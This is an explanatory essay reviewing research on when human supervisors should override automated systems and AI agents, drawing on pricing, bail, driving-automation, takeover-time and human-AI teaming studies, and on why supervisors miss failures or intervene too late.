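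Human intervention generally beat autonomy in three of the four tunnels. The exception was scenario 3, where the robot covered more ground alone. It had no serious trouble until late in the run, when it came to a junction and chose a long tunnel it had already explored over a short one it hadn't. Only a few participants recognised and corrected this mistake. People in the study by Teegavarapu and colleagues tended to step in when a robot's progress stalled, which doesn't happen when a robot drives smoothly down the wrong tunnel.

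These results don't prove that waiting is better. Each person had only one waypoint per tunnel, so a novice who used it early couldn't help the robot when the planned failure came. Supervisors who can intervene repeatedly don't have this problem. The groups also differed in where they sent the robot. In scenario 1, novices and intermediates directed it into the narrow tunnel, while experienced participants steered it away from the trouble. The statistical tests also appear to treat all 108 trials as independent, although each person contributed four, so the differences between groups are less certain than reported.

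### Blocking overrides at random

Zalando, a European online fashion retailer, uses an algorithm to price most of its products. Managers who specialise in one kind of clothing watch those prices and may replace them with larger discounts. This is close to monitoring as the term is used here, because the algorithm's price stands if nobody acts. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two field experiments in which the company blocked some of these overrides at random.

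The managers may know about a new trend before it appears in the sales data, but they apply the same discount in every country, while the algorithm can set a different price for each. Either factor could matter more, so the researchers used the company's own forecasts to rank the proposed overrides, comparing the expected profit margin at the manager's price with the expected margin at the algorithm's price.

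The smaller experiment covered about 33,000 products in 12 countries for 15 days, and only included overrides from the worse half of this ranking. The managers didn't know about it, so they couldn't adapt to it. The larger experiment covered about 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days, and blocked overrides regardless of rank. The table shows the effect of blocking on products that would otherwise have had a manager's price.

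| Effect of blocking | Only overrides with poor forecasts | All overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Price | +30% | +14% |
| Sales | −65% | −39% |
| Revenue | −60% | −38% |
| Profit | +237% | No significant change |

The 237 percent profit figure is probably so large because these products were making little money to begin with. Even so, managers clearly lost the company money with this group of overrides.

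In the larger experiment, the average combines two different results. Blocking the better-ranked half of the overrides reduced profit, so those overrides had been helping. Blocking the worse-ranked half seemed to raise profit, but the estimate was too imprecise to be sure. Huelden and colleagues conclude that the company should neither accept every override nor ban them all, and could use the forecasts to block the bad ones. But a fortnight is a short time to judge a discount. Clothes that don't sell at the higher price may need a deeper discount later, and the experiments would have missed that loss.

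*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) found similarly mixed results when merchants at a car-parts retailer could override a data-driven tool. Their overrides reduced profit overall, but the merchants did better than the tool on products whose sales were still growing and worse on mature and declining ones. This is probably because a growing product has little sales history for the tool to learn from, so what a merchant has heard from customers or suppliers is more useful. Most of what a merchant knows about an older product is probably already in the data.

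### Which judges improve on the algorithm?

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic US city. It uses a quasi-experiment because no court would block judges' decisions at random. An algorithm gives each defendant a risk score and recommends release or detention before trial. Judges overrode the recommendation in 18 percent of cases. They detained 12 percent of the people the algorithm would have released, and released 54 percent of those it would have detained.

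An algorithm's bail recommendation is advice, since the judge makes every decision, but it still influences judges somewhat as a default would. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. Recommendations to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in borderline cases.

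The judges' legal task is to release most defendants while limiting misconduct. Misconduct means missing a court date or being arrested again, which only released defendants can do. If a judge detains someone the algorithm would have released, nobody learns how that person would have behaved. The estimated share of judges who did worse than the algorithm therefore ranges from 0 to 98 percent, depending on whether one assumes that every detained person would have behaved well or that every one would have behaved badly.

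Angelova and colleagues narrowed this range by using the court's rota, which assigned defendants to judges more or less at random. The 62 judges therefore saw similar defendants, but they released different shares of them. As a made-up example, suppose three judges release 80, 90 and 95 percent of the defendants below a certain risk score, and 12, 14 and 15 percent of those released then commit misconduct. A straight line through these points reaches 16 percent at a release rate of 100 percent. That is an estimate of the misconduct rate if everyone below this score went free, as they would if the algorithm decided alone.

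The next step is to find a judge who releases the same share of all defendants as the algorithm would at that cutoff. If 18 percent of the people this judge releases commit misconduct, the judge has chosen worse than the algorithm. The release rates must match because a strict judge can reduce misconduct just by detaining more people, without being better at predicting who is dangerous. The researchers repeated the estimate for many cutoffs so that they could compare every judge with the algorithm.

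On average, judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10 percent beat it. Nearly 70 percent of the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

The better and weaker judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for similar-looking defendants. They also had similar amounts of experience, although the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The groups seem to differ in how they used information that the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing an unrelated case in which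 the defendant had allegedly committed a serious violent offence while on release.

These explanations are less certain than the scores, because the researchers did not assign judges to use particular kinds of information. The scores are based on the assumption that judges care only about misconduct, as the law requires. The results were similar when the researchers changed the definition of misconduct or analyzed defendants separately by race, age and charge, which makes it less likely that the weaker judges were pursuing other goals.

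Public pressure changed how often judges overrode the algorithm but not how well they chose. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that just before a competitive re-election, judges were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, while misconduct rates hardly changed.

### Results across hundreds of experiments

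*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone, and the two together. The review reports the differences in standard deviations, using Hedges' *g*. A value of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

| Comparison | Hedges' *g* |
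|---|---|
| Combination compared with the human alone | +0.64 |
| Combination compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, for tasks with a fixed set of choices | −0.27 |
| The same, for tasks that involve creating something | +0.19 |
| The same, where the human was better alone | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 |

AI usually helped people, but on average the combination did worse than the stronger of the two would have done alone. The gain on creative tasks rests on only 34 results and isn't statistically different from zero. Results also varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to any particular system. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, points out that the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone show no overall loss.

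The results depended most on whether the human or the AI was better alone. In one set of experiments in the review, the AI was 73 percent accurate on each of two tasks. People identified 81 percent of bird pictures correctly alone and 90 percent with the AI. They spotted fake hotel reviews 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with the AI, which is worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the machine. If that is right, supervisors will find it hardest to know when to override on tasks where the agent is better than they are, and those tasks will become more common as AI improves.

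*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a later review, found much the same with newer, generative AI systems. It used AI agents to search for and analyse experiments, and collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. Humans and AI together beat the human alone by 0.53, but fell short of whichever was better alone, the human or the AI, by 0.35. The second figure is based on only 171 results, because most studies never measured the AI by itself. Combinations did better where the human and the AI handled different parts of the task. This is only a correlation, and tasks that are easy to divide may differ in other ways, but it fits the search-and-rescue missions, where operators mostly set priorities and left the driving to the robots.

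### Advice experiments and monitoring

In more than 95 percent of the systems in the 2024 review, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. The review therefore mostly covers AI advice, which takes effect only if a person accepts it.

The loss of 0.54 where the AI is better may therefore overstate the harm in monitoring, because a supervisor has to intervene to spoil a good decision and usually won't. At Zalando, managers changed only about 7 percent of daily prices. The gain of 0.46 where the human is better may also overstate the benefit, since it comes from people who looked at every case, and a supervisor whose attention lapses will leave some of the agent's errors in place.

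The experiments tend to score each case separately, so their averages leave out what happens after a supervisor hands back control. Most also measure overall accuracy, which treats all errors alike. Vaccaro and colleagues note that it may be worth keeping a person involved in fields such as radiology, even when the AI is more accurate on average, if the person prevents rare but very serious mistakes. An experiment that shows each participant a few dozen ordinary cases will contain almost none of those mistakes, so it can't show whether people would catch them.

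## Why do supervisors miss failures or step in too late?

Supervisors miss failures or step in too late for at least four reasons. Their attention may fade because nothing happens for a long time. They may stop checking because the agent is usually right. They may look up in time but no longer understand the situation, or be too out of practice to take over. Or they may see the problem and leave it alone because they believe the agent will handle it. These problems need different remedies. For example, a reminder to watch the road can help a driver who has looked away, but not one who is already looking at the obstacle.

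### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial plant can make its operators' job harder. In her account, designers who think people are unreliable automate as much as they can, leaving operators with the tasks the designers couldn't work out how to automate. The operators also have to watch the automatic system, and take over or call someone more experienced if it goes wrong.

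Taking over requires manual skill. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and the output swings around the target. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has only been watching may perform like a beginner. Takeovers also tend to happen when something is wrong with the process, which calls for more skill than usual.

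Operators also need to know how a plant behaves. They learn this by acting on it and seeing the results, and they remember best what they use often. Bainbridge worried that automated plants were relying on people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack this experience. Operators must also know what the process is doing now. On manual plants, some came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who has to take over suddenly from an automatic system doesn't have that time.

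Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can alert them to problems, but then somebody must notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write down readings doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to control.

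If designers installed a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator can't check those decisions properly and can only judge whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task". The most successful systems may also need the most operator training, because their operators get so little practice.

"Impossible" fits supervision by an operator who has the same data as the computer and less ability to process it, but it is too strong for supervision in general. Some of Zalando's managers improved on its pricing algorithm, probably because they had information it lacked. The evidence on skill loss is also thin, since comparing experienced operators with beginners shows the value of practice but not how quickly skills fade without it. Bainbridge describes one plant where managers had to be present at night to keep the operators from switching the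 process to manual, even though running it manually would have kept the operators in practice.

### Attention fades when nothing happens

The half-hour limit comes from the psychologist Norman Mackworth, who had people watch a pointer move around a clock face and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of them as the session went on. Researchers have since found a similar decline, called the vigilance decrement, in people who watch for computer intrusions, operate partly automated trains or monitor industrial processes.

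Signal detection theory allows two explanations for the extra misses. Supervisors may get worse at telling a failure from normal operation because their attention lapses. Or they may tell the two apart just as well but require more evidence before acting, because failures have turned out to be rare. In that case they will also make fewer needless interventions, so a researcher who counts only misses can't tell which explanation is right. The difference matters because requiring more evidence is partly justified when failures are rare.

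### Complacency and automation bias

Complacency means checking an automated system less than one should because it usually works. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh induced complacency in a flight simulation (*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, 1993). Forty people each completed four 30-minute sessions, steering and managing fuel by hand while an automatic routine checked for system malfunctions. Participants were supposed to catch the malfunctions that the routine missed.

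The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at catching its misses than people with the alternating one. Since the constant condition included both reliable and unreliable automation, steady performance, and not only good performance, seems to have encouraged complacency.

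Participants whose only task was monitoring caught the failures very efficiently, whether or not the reliability varied. This separates complacency from the vigilance decrement, which appears even when people have only one task. The result also seems to conflict with the half-hour limit, but an experimenter has to fit enough failures into a short session to measure how many of them people catch, so participants had far more to respond to than an operator whose plant runs normally for weeks.

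Automation bias is a related tendency to let a machine's output replace one's own checking. It leads to errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning, and errors of commission, where a person acts on a wrong instruction. A supervisor may therefore miss a needed intervention or make a needless one, such as braking hard because of a false alarm. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed research on complacency and automation bias and found both in experts as well as beginners. It concluded that simple practice doesn't overcome complacency, and that training and instructions don't prevent automation bias.

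### Losing track of the situation

Situation awareness is knowing what is happening around you, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. For example, a driver may see brake lights ahead but not have noticed that the lane to the left is full.

Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied how automation affects this awareness. People did a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that makes decisions from stored rules. Endsley and Kiris varied how much control people kept, then made the system fail. People with low situation awareness took longer to make decisions after the failure, and how much awareness people lost depended strongly on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris think people most likely lost awareness because they shifted from working things out themselves to passively receiving the results. If so, a supervisor could watch the display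 constantly and still be slow to take over.

A later meta-analysis by Onnasch and others combined 18 studies from aviation, process control and similar fields. According to *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), the meta-analysis found that more automation improved routine performance but reduced people's awareness and made it harder for them to recover when something went wrong.

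A supervisor who takes control in time may still perform poorly. *Automation Aftereffects* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues) describes simulator studies in which people drove worse by hand after a period of automated driving. They responded late and swerved more aggressively, and longer periods of automation seemed to make this worse. These effects occurred within a single drive, so they don't show how years of supervising affect skill. Both the aftereffects and any long-term loss of skill would lower *q*, the chance in the earlier calculation that a takeover rescues a failing task.

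### How long does a takeover take?

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Takeover time was measured from when a request or hazard appeared to when the driver steered, braked or pressed a button. The overall average was 2.72 seconds. At 70 km/h, a car travels about 53 metres in that time.

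The averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Zhang and colleagues looked for the causes by comparing pairs of conditions within the same study.

| Comparison | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a device, compared with not holding one | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with alert | +1.19 s |
| Hands-free visual task, compared with no other task | +0.29 s |
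| Takeover request, compared with none | −0.58 s |
| Sound or vibration, compared with a visual request only | −1.41 s |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s |
| More time available, compared with less | +1.35 s |

The results for closed eyes and for sound or vibration each come from five or fewer studies. The last row shows that a slow takeover isn't necessarily a bad one. The longest average came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, where drivers had no reason to hurry. Zhang and colleagues suggest separating how fast drivers can take over from how fast they want to.

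Within studies that compared takeovers with and without a request, drivers took over faster when they received one. Across the whole collection of studies, takeovers with a request were slower on average (2.75 seconds, versus 2.40 without one). But studies with requests also tended to give drivers other tasks and more time, so comparisons between studies can be misleading.

These figures probably understate the delay for a supervisor who gets no warning, because the car asked the driver to take over in 486 of the 520 observations. Only five of the studies used a real car. An average response time also leaves out anyone who never responds. It is a poor basis for setting a safe warning time, because many drivers take longer than the average, and response times varied more in conditions with longer averages.

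### Drivers who crashed with their eyes on the road

In three experiments by Victor and colleagues, drivers supervised a Volvo that followed another car around a test track at up to 70 km/h. Where the drivers were looking is important, because a failure to see an obstacle would be easy to blame on inattention.

In the first experiment, 30 people received brief instructions to supervise the Volvo and no reminders to pay attention. Eleven of them looked away from the road for more than eight seconds at a time. After half an hour, the Volvo reached an inflatable car in the road. One driver was asleep by then, and only one had begun steering before the Volvo braked automatically.

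In the other two experiments, the Volvo didn't brake or give a warning. After 30 minutes, the car ahead swerved, revealing either an inflatable car or a filled garbage bag about three seconds away. Drivers received reminders if they looked away too much, and one group also had to keep their hands on the wheel.

| Preparation | Reminders | Drivers | Hit the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-page manual | Eyes on the road | 16 | 5 |
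| 30-minute class | Eyes on the road | 30 | 7 |
| 30-minute class | Eyes on the road and hands on the wheel | 30 | 9 |

Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28 percent) hit the object. The class had told people that the car didn't detect objects on the road and had shown a video of a driver having to avoid one. Neither the class nor the hands-on-wheel rule had a clear effect, since the differences between conditions were not statistically significant. Drivers in the group with the manual had also seen the car drift out of its lane 15 minutes earlier. Six of the 16 let it drift, and five later hit the garbage bag.

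In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) studied the videos of these 76 drivers in more detail. All but one had their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds, so at least 20 of the 21 who crashed were looking ahead. A third of those who crashed never put their hands on the wheel, and about half never steered.

The timing of the drivers' reactions suggests that most of them took in what was ahead, although looking ahead doesn't prove that they did. The object was briefly visible about 11 seconds before the car reached it, then the car in front hid it again. Pipkorn and colleagues compared drivers who afterwards reported high trust that the car would handle the situation with drivers who reported low trust.

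| Typical time before reaching the object | High trust | Low trust |
|---|---|---|
| First sign of surprise | 7.6 s | 7.3 s |
| Hands on the wheel, if not there already | 1.2 s | 2.4 s |
| Start of steering | 1.1 s | 1.9 s |

The two groups showed surprise at about the same time, but the high-trust drivers started steering 0.8 seconds later, in which time the car travels about 16 metres. All 21 crashes were among the 46 high-trust drivers, and 95 percent of those who crashed said they had expected the car to act. They said this after the event, though, and drivers who had just hit a garbage bag may have found trust in the car an easy explanation.

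Inattention still played a part. Among the 60 drivers who took the class, six of the 16 who crashed had glanced away during the last five seconds, compared with about three of the 44 who didn't crash. About 70 percent of all the drivers who crashed had paid little attention to the road earlier in the drive. Someone who thinks the car can handle everything has less reason to watch the road, so this false belief can cause inattention as well as a late response. The experiments show that keeping a driver's eyes on the road isn't enough, but they don't show that it is unimportant.

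The crash rate probably doesn't apply to real traffic. The participants were Volvo employees on a closed track, with a safety driver in the car and soft obstacles. Some said afterwards that a collision probably wouldn't have been dangerous, and two of the five who crashed in the second experiment had chosen not to intervene. None of the experiments had people drive by hand towards the same obstacle, so we can't tell how many crashes were due to automation.

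A simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, compared driving by hand with Level 2, in which the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises. Drivers began to respond to hazards significantly later under Level 2, with less time left before a collision. Automation significantly affected when drivers first looked at the hazard in only one type of event, and the researchers think that result may be due to chance. This fits the Volvo results, where the delay came mostly between seeing the problem and acting on it.

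### Supervised driving on public roads

Crash investigations involve real traffic, but investigators have a harder time establishing what the driver was thinking. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode*, from the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, covers two collisions in which Ford Mustang Mach-Es hit stationary vehicles at highway speeds. Both cars were using BlueCruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel but requires them to keep watching the road. Neither the drivers nor the automation braked or tried to steer around the stopped vehicles, as CNN (2026) reported.

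In San Antonio, investigators blamed distraction, probably by the car's navigation screen, and traced it to overreliance on the automation, according to findings quoted by Collision Repair Mag. They also found that Ford's driver-monitoring system did not effectively prevent visual distraction. In Philadelphia, the NTSB blamed alcohol and distraction, probably from a phone, and again cited overreliance. That driver was also going about 27 mph over the speed limit in a work zone.

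Both drivers therefore seem to have been looking elsewhere, unlike most of those who crashed on the Volvo track. "Overreliance" could mean that they believed the car would stop for anything, or that they had got used to not watching. It is hard to know how much automation contributed to the Philadelphia crash, since the driver was drunk and speeding and might have crashed without it.

A system may also fail to warn its supervisor in time. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), by the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, examines nine crashes, one of them fatal, involving Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) in conditions such as sun glare and airborne dust. FSD relies on cameras and is supposed to warn the driver when visibility is too poor for them. In these crashes, it failed to detect the poor conditions or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. In March 2026,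 NHTSA opened a more detailed investigation covering about 3.2 million vehicles.

A driver who sees glare can't tell how badly it affects the cameras, so without a timely alert, the driver has to know in advance that glare is a weakness. The product's name, "Full Self-Driving", may have encouraged the opposite belief. Newsday notes that regulators and car experts have called the name misleading, and Tesla has since added "(Supervised)" to it. The nine crashes don't show how often drivers miss such failures, partly because gaps in Tesla's data may have left some crashes unreported, according to NHTSA.

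### Can complacency be rational?

Checking a reliable agent less often can be sensible, because supervisors usually have other things to do. Suppose each check costs *m*, the agent fails λ times an hour on average, and an unnoticed failure costs *L* for every hour it continues. If the supervisor checks every *T* hours and always recognises a failure, they will find it *T*/2 hours late on average. The total cost per hour is then

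m/T + λ·L·T/2

which is lowest when

T = √(2m / (λL))

Suppose a supervisor loses 1 point for each check and 2,000 points for each hour a failure goes unnoticed. If the agent fails once every 10 hours on average, the supervisor loses the fewest points by checking every six minutes. If it fails once every 1,000 hours, the best interval is an hour. The supervisor then notices failures an average of 30 minutes late instead of three, but the average total loss falls from 20 points an hour to 2. Late detection alone therefore doesn't prove that a supervisor was complacent.

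To tell the difference, researchers need to measure both what supervisors miss and how often they check, and compare that rate with how often they should check. They could also change the conditions and see whether supervisors adjust. A supervisor who allocates attention sensibly should check more when failures become more likely or more serious, or when checking becomes easier, while a complacent one will check as often as before.

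The flight-simulation results partly fit the sensible explanation. People caught failures well when they had no other tasks competing for their attention, and changing reliability is a good reason to keep checking. But a sensible supervisor should check an unreliable routine more than a reliable one even if both are steady, and the main difference Parasuraman and colleagues report is between steady and changing reliability. Instructions don't cure automation bias, but that doesn't settle the question either, because telling people to be careful doesn't reduce their other work.

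Drivers seem to adjust their attention to how much a system requires. CarExpert reports on a study of Tesla's Autopilot in which drivers received 26 percent more initial attention reminders per mile in the fourth week than in the first, but 64 percent fewer escalated warnings. They had apparently learned to respond just in time, and they spent more of the period around each reminder disengaged from driving. This may be efficient from the driver's point of view, but other people share the risk, as in Philadelphia, where the two people killed were in the cars that the Mustang hit.

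Most of the Volvo crashes are harder to explain as a sensible use of attention. The drivers were already looking ahead and could have steered with almost no effort, but they misjudged what the car would do. Half an hour of smooth driving behind another vehicle is good evidence that a car can stay in its lane and keep its distance, but little evidence of whether it will avoid a garbage bag. One driver who crashed after taking the class explained that the car had been braking for the vehicle in front, so it seemed reasonable to expect it to brake for an obstacle too.

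## What does a supervisor need to know before stepping in?

A supervisor judging whether an override is worthwhile needs to know what the agent is about to do, how likely it is to fail in this situation, how well they would do in its place, what is at stake, and how much time is left. An otherwise sensible decision can fail if any of this information is missing.

Suppose a programmer sees a coding agent delete a folder of tests and stops it at once. The agent was about to replace them with better ones, and now the project has no tests. The programmer saw the action but didn't know what the agent would do next. Many of the Volvo drivers who crashed made the opposite mistake. They saw the obstacle but expected the car to steer around it.

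A supervisor needs to know how likely the system is to fail in the current situation. Suppose a warehouse robot has lifted 10,000 cardboard boxes without dropping one, so its supervisor looks away as it reaches for a glass bottle. The robot has no record with bottles, so the supervisor doesn't know how likely it is to drop one.

Even a supervisor who correctly predicts a failure also needs to know whether they would do better than the system. Suppose a drone is struggling in gusty wind and will probably hit a tree. Its operator, who has only flown in calm air, takes over and hits the tree sooner than the system would have.

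Stakes can differ between actions that look the same. An AI agent that sends emails might pick the wrong recipient 2 percent of the time. That is tolerable for a lunch invitation but not for a patient's test results, and a supervisor who sees only "sending email" can't tell which it is. (Researchers call a state where the choice of action matters much more than usual a "critical state".)

A supervisor needs to know how much time is left to act. A plant operator who sees a tank filling might shut down the whole process, even though the tank won't overflow for 40 minutes and the operator has time to phone and find out that a valve opens automatically. A driver who notices a stopped lorry one second before impact has too little time to take over, because drivers in takeover experiments needed almost three seconds on average.

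Supervisors don't need exact figures for any of this. In the earlier example, stepping in was worthwhile once the chance of failure passed about 11 percent, so the supervisor needed to tell a 5 percent chance from a 15 percent chance, but not 30 percent from 50.

### Two robots with the same average

An average can hide where an agent fails, as with the four-lane car, and whether its failures follow a pattern. Suppose two delivery robots each complete 900 of 1,000 deliveries. Robot A fails on half of its 200 gravel deliveries and completes all the others. Robot B fails on a tenth of its deliveries on every surface, for no visible reason. A supervisor who drives either robot by remote control completes 80 percent of deliveries on any surface.

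| When the supervisor takes over | Completed with robot A | Completed with robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 900 | 900 |
| Always | 800 | 800 |
| On gravel (200 deliveries) | 960 | 880 |
| On wet gravel only (100 deliveries) | 930 | 890 |
| On gravel and grass (400 deliveries) | 920 | 860 |

A supervisor who knew only the averages would never take over, because 80 percent is worse than 90. That is right for robot B, but it loses 60 deliveries with robot A. In the last two rows, the supervisor has roughly the right idea about robot A but sets the threshold for taking over in the wrong place. This supervisor still does better than one with no idea, but loses half or more of the possible gain.

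Robot A would be the better choice even if it failed on every gravel delivery. Its own success rate would drop to 80 percent, but the pair would still complete 960 deliveries, because the supervisor handles all the gravel deliveries anyway. This advantage depends on the supervisor being able to recognise the conditions in which the robot fails. If robot A's failures depended on the temperature of a hidden component, they would look as random to the supervisor as robot B's.

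### How people learn where a system fails

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested whether people can learn this kind of pattern. Online workers judged whether objects on a simulated assembly line were defective. An AI called Marvin recommended an answer for each object. A worker who accepted it earned 4 cents if Marvin was right and lost 16 cents if Marvin was wrong. Workers could instead press a "compute" button, which gave the correct answer but earned them nothing. Accepting was worthwhile only if Marvin's chance of error was below 20 percent.

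The researchers randomly chose the rule that determined which objects were defective, so workers couldn't get good at the task itself. They could score well only by learning Marvin's "error boundary", which separates the cases a system gets right from the ones it gets wrong. In one version, Marvin erred only on small circles. One worker first learned to distrust small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and then worked out that colour didn't matter. Most of this worker's bad decisions came before round 45.

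Workers scored higher when the boundary of Marvin's failures was simple, covering one combination of features, such as red squares, rather than two, such as red squares and small circles. Scores also generally fell when objects had more visible features, since workers had more possible patterns to consider.

It also mattered how consistently Marvin's errors followed the pattern. In some versions, Marvin failed on only 70 or 85 percent of the objects that fitted the pattern and was always right about those that didn't, and workers still improved with practice. In another version, Marvin failed on 85 percent of the objects that fitted the pattern and 15 percent of those that didn't. Only about half of the workers chose the best action in that version, and they hardly improved.

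Bansal and colleagues conclude that equally accurate systems can produce different team results, and that developers should sometimes accept a slightly less accurate system if its errors are easier to learn. The experiment supports this, but it probably makes learning look easier than it is. Each condition had only 25 workers, and the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to remove spam, which may also have removed honest workers who never found the pattern. In the version with errors on both sides, accepting Marvin's answer for an object outside the pattern gained only 1 cent on average, so some workers may not have thought it worth the risk. The experiment also tested advice, and workers saw every object and got feedback after each choice.

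Knowledge of a system's errors can also go out of date. Bansal and colleagues describe their earlier finding that updating an AI to a more accurate version can make the team perform worse if the new version fails on cases where people had learned to trust the old one.

Few studies have compared different patterns of AI errors, according to *Navigating AI Errors* (2026). In one that did, *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. The tool failed one, three or five times, on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents if it produced the right diagram.

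The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. Someone who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the same rate, and didn't mind risk, should have bid about 45, 35 and 25 cents. Bids therefore fell as errors increased, but by much less than they should have. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, though, and may have bid low because they doubted their ability to do so. Bids did not differ significantly between errors on simple diagrams and errors on complex ones. A supervisor would need to trust the tool less on the kind of diagram it had got wrong, but these averages don't show whether participants bid less for that kind.

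### Knowing how a system works

Explaining how a system works doesn't necessarily teach people where it fails. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people to write a cover letter with an AI assistant that suggested sentences. Half watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant, and the other half watched a nine-minute video that also explained how it generated suggestions. The researchers had planted a spelling or grammar mistake in two of every five suggestions.

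People who watched the longer video understood the system better, but they accepted more of the faulty suggestions and made more errors for the length of their letters. Rismani and colleagues think these participants may have trusted the assistant too much because they felt they understood it. Lack of skill probably doesn't explain this, since participants rated their English writing at 4.5 out of 5 on average and most noticed mistakes in the suggestions.

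The evidence is weak, however. In a pilot study with eight people, the better-informed group instead accepted fewer faulty suggestions. The group that watched the longer video also included fewer native English speakers (10 of 24, compared with 16 of 24), although follow-up tests didn't find that this explained the difference in accepted mistakes. Neither video warned people about the planted mistakes, so the study didn't test whether describing the assistant's weaknesses would help.

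### How well would the supervisor do?

Marvin's "compute" button always gave the right answer, so workers never had to judge whether they could do better than the AI, as most supervisors must. Suppose an agent fails in 15 of every 100 cases of a certain kind. A supervisor who expects to fail in only 5 of those 100 cases will take over every time, hoping to prevent ten failures. If the supervisor would actually fail in 25, taking over causes ten extra failures. Supervisors who underestimate themselves will leave the agent alone too often.

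A supervisor needs to know how well they perform in the cases where the agent fails, because their average performance can be as misleading as the agent's. A driver and a car might each handle 90 percent of situations correctly. The driver could in principle rescue the car every time if they fail in different situations, but not at all if they fail in the same ones, such as thick fog. Bainbridge warned that a supervisor's skill may also fade during long periods of watching.

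Confidence is a poor substitute for this knowledge, as the novices in the tunnel experiment showed. Misleading advice from an AI can make the problem worse. According to *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (2026), it can leave operators confidently wrong, so that the mistake can't be detected from their decisions or their confidence.

Supervisors could learn about their own skill by recording what they would have done in a sample of cases while letting the agent act. This is easy in demand forecasting but much harder in driving, where nobody finds out how the driver's plan would have turned out.

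### Information the agent lacks

A supervisor who performs worse than the agent on average may still know something important that the agent doesn't. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a doctor who knows that a patient isn't taking their medication, which isn't in the electronic records the AI uses.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) uses a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, to study this outside the laboratory. Workers on a child-welfare hotline there decide whether to send a social worker to investigate a reported family. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that uses government records to calculate a risk score from 1 to 20. If the score for a child's risk of removal from home reached 18, the tool labelled the case a "mandatory screen-in", and workers needed a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

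Some of the database queries behind the score wrongly returned zeros. Most displayed scores were still close to correct, but some were far off. The researchers later recalculated the scores and compared them with what the workers had done.

| Cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15 | Investigated | Case opened after investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct score was higher | Almost 60% | More than half |
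| All others | About 30% | 15% |

Workers investigated the underestimated cases about twice as often as others with similar displayed scores. The last column suggests they were right to, since social workers who visited these families were much more likely to open a case.

Workers were less successful when the score was too high. They investigated 57 percent of the cases wrongly labelled mandatory, compared with 66 percent of all cases with that label. Some of the wrongly labelled families may have needed an investigation for other reasons. Below the highest scores, workers showed no clear sign of correcting overestimates.

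The workers did take the tool into account. After it was introduced, they investigated about the same share of cases as before (around 45 percent), but their choices matched the correct scores more closely. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that workers heard the calls, could still look up the original records, and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The researchers don't know whether workers hired after the tool was introduced would do as well.

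The workers may not have realised that any particular score was wrong. If a caller described something alarming, a worker might have ordered an investigation whatever the score was. If so, the workers corrected many errors without discovering the fault that caused them. A supervisor who has independent information can therefore be useful even if they understand the machine poorly.

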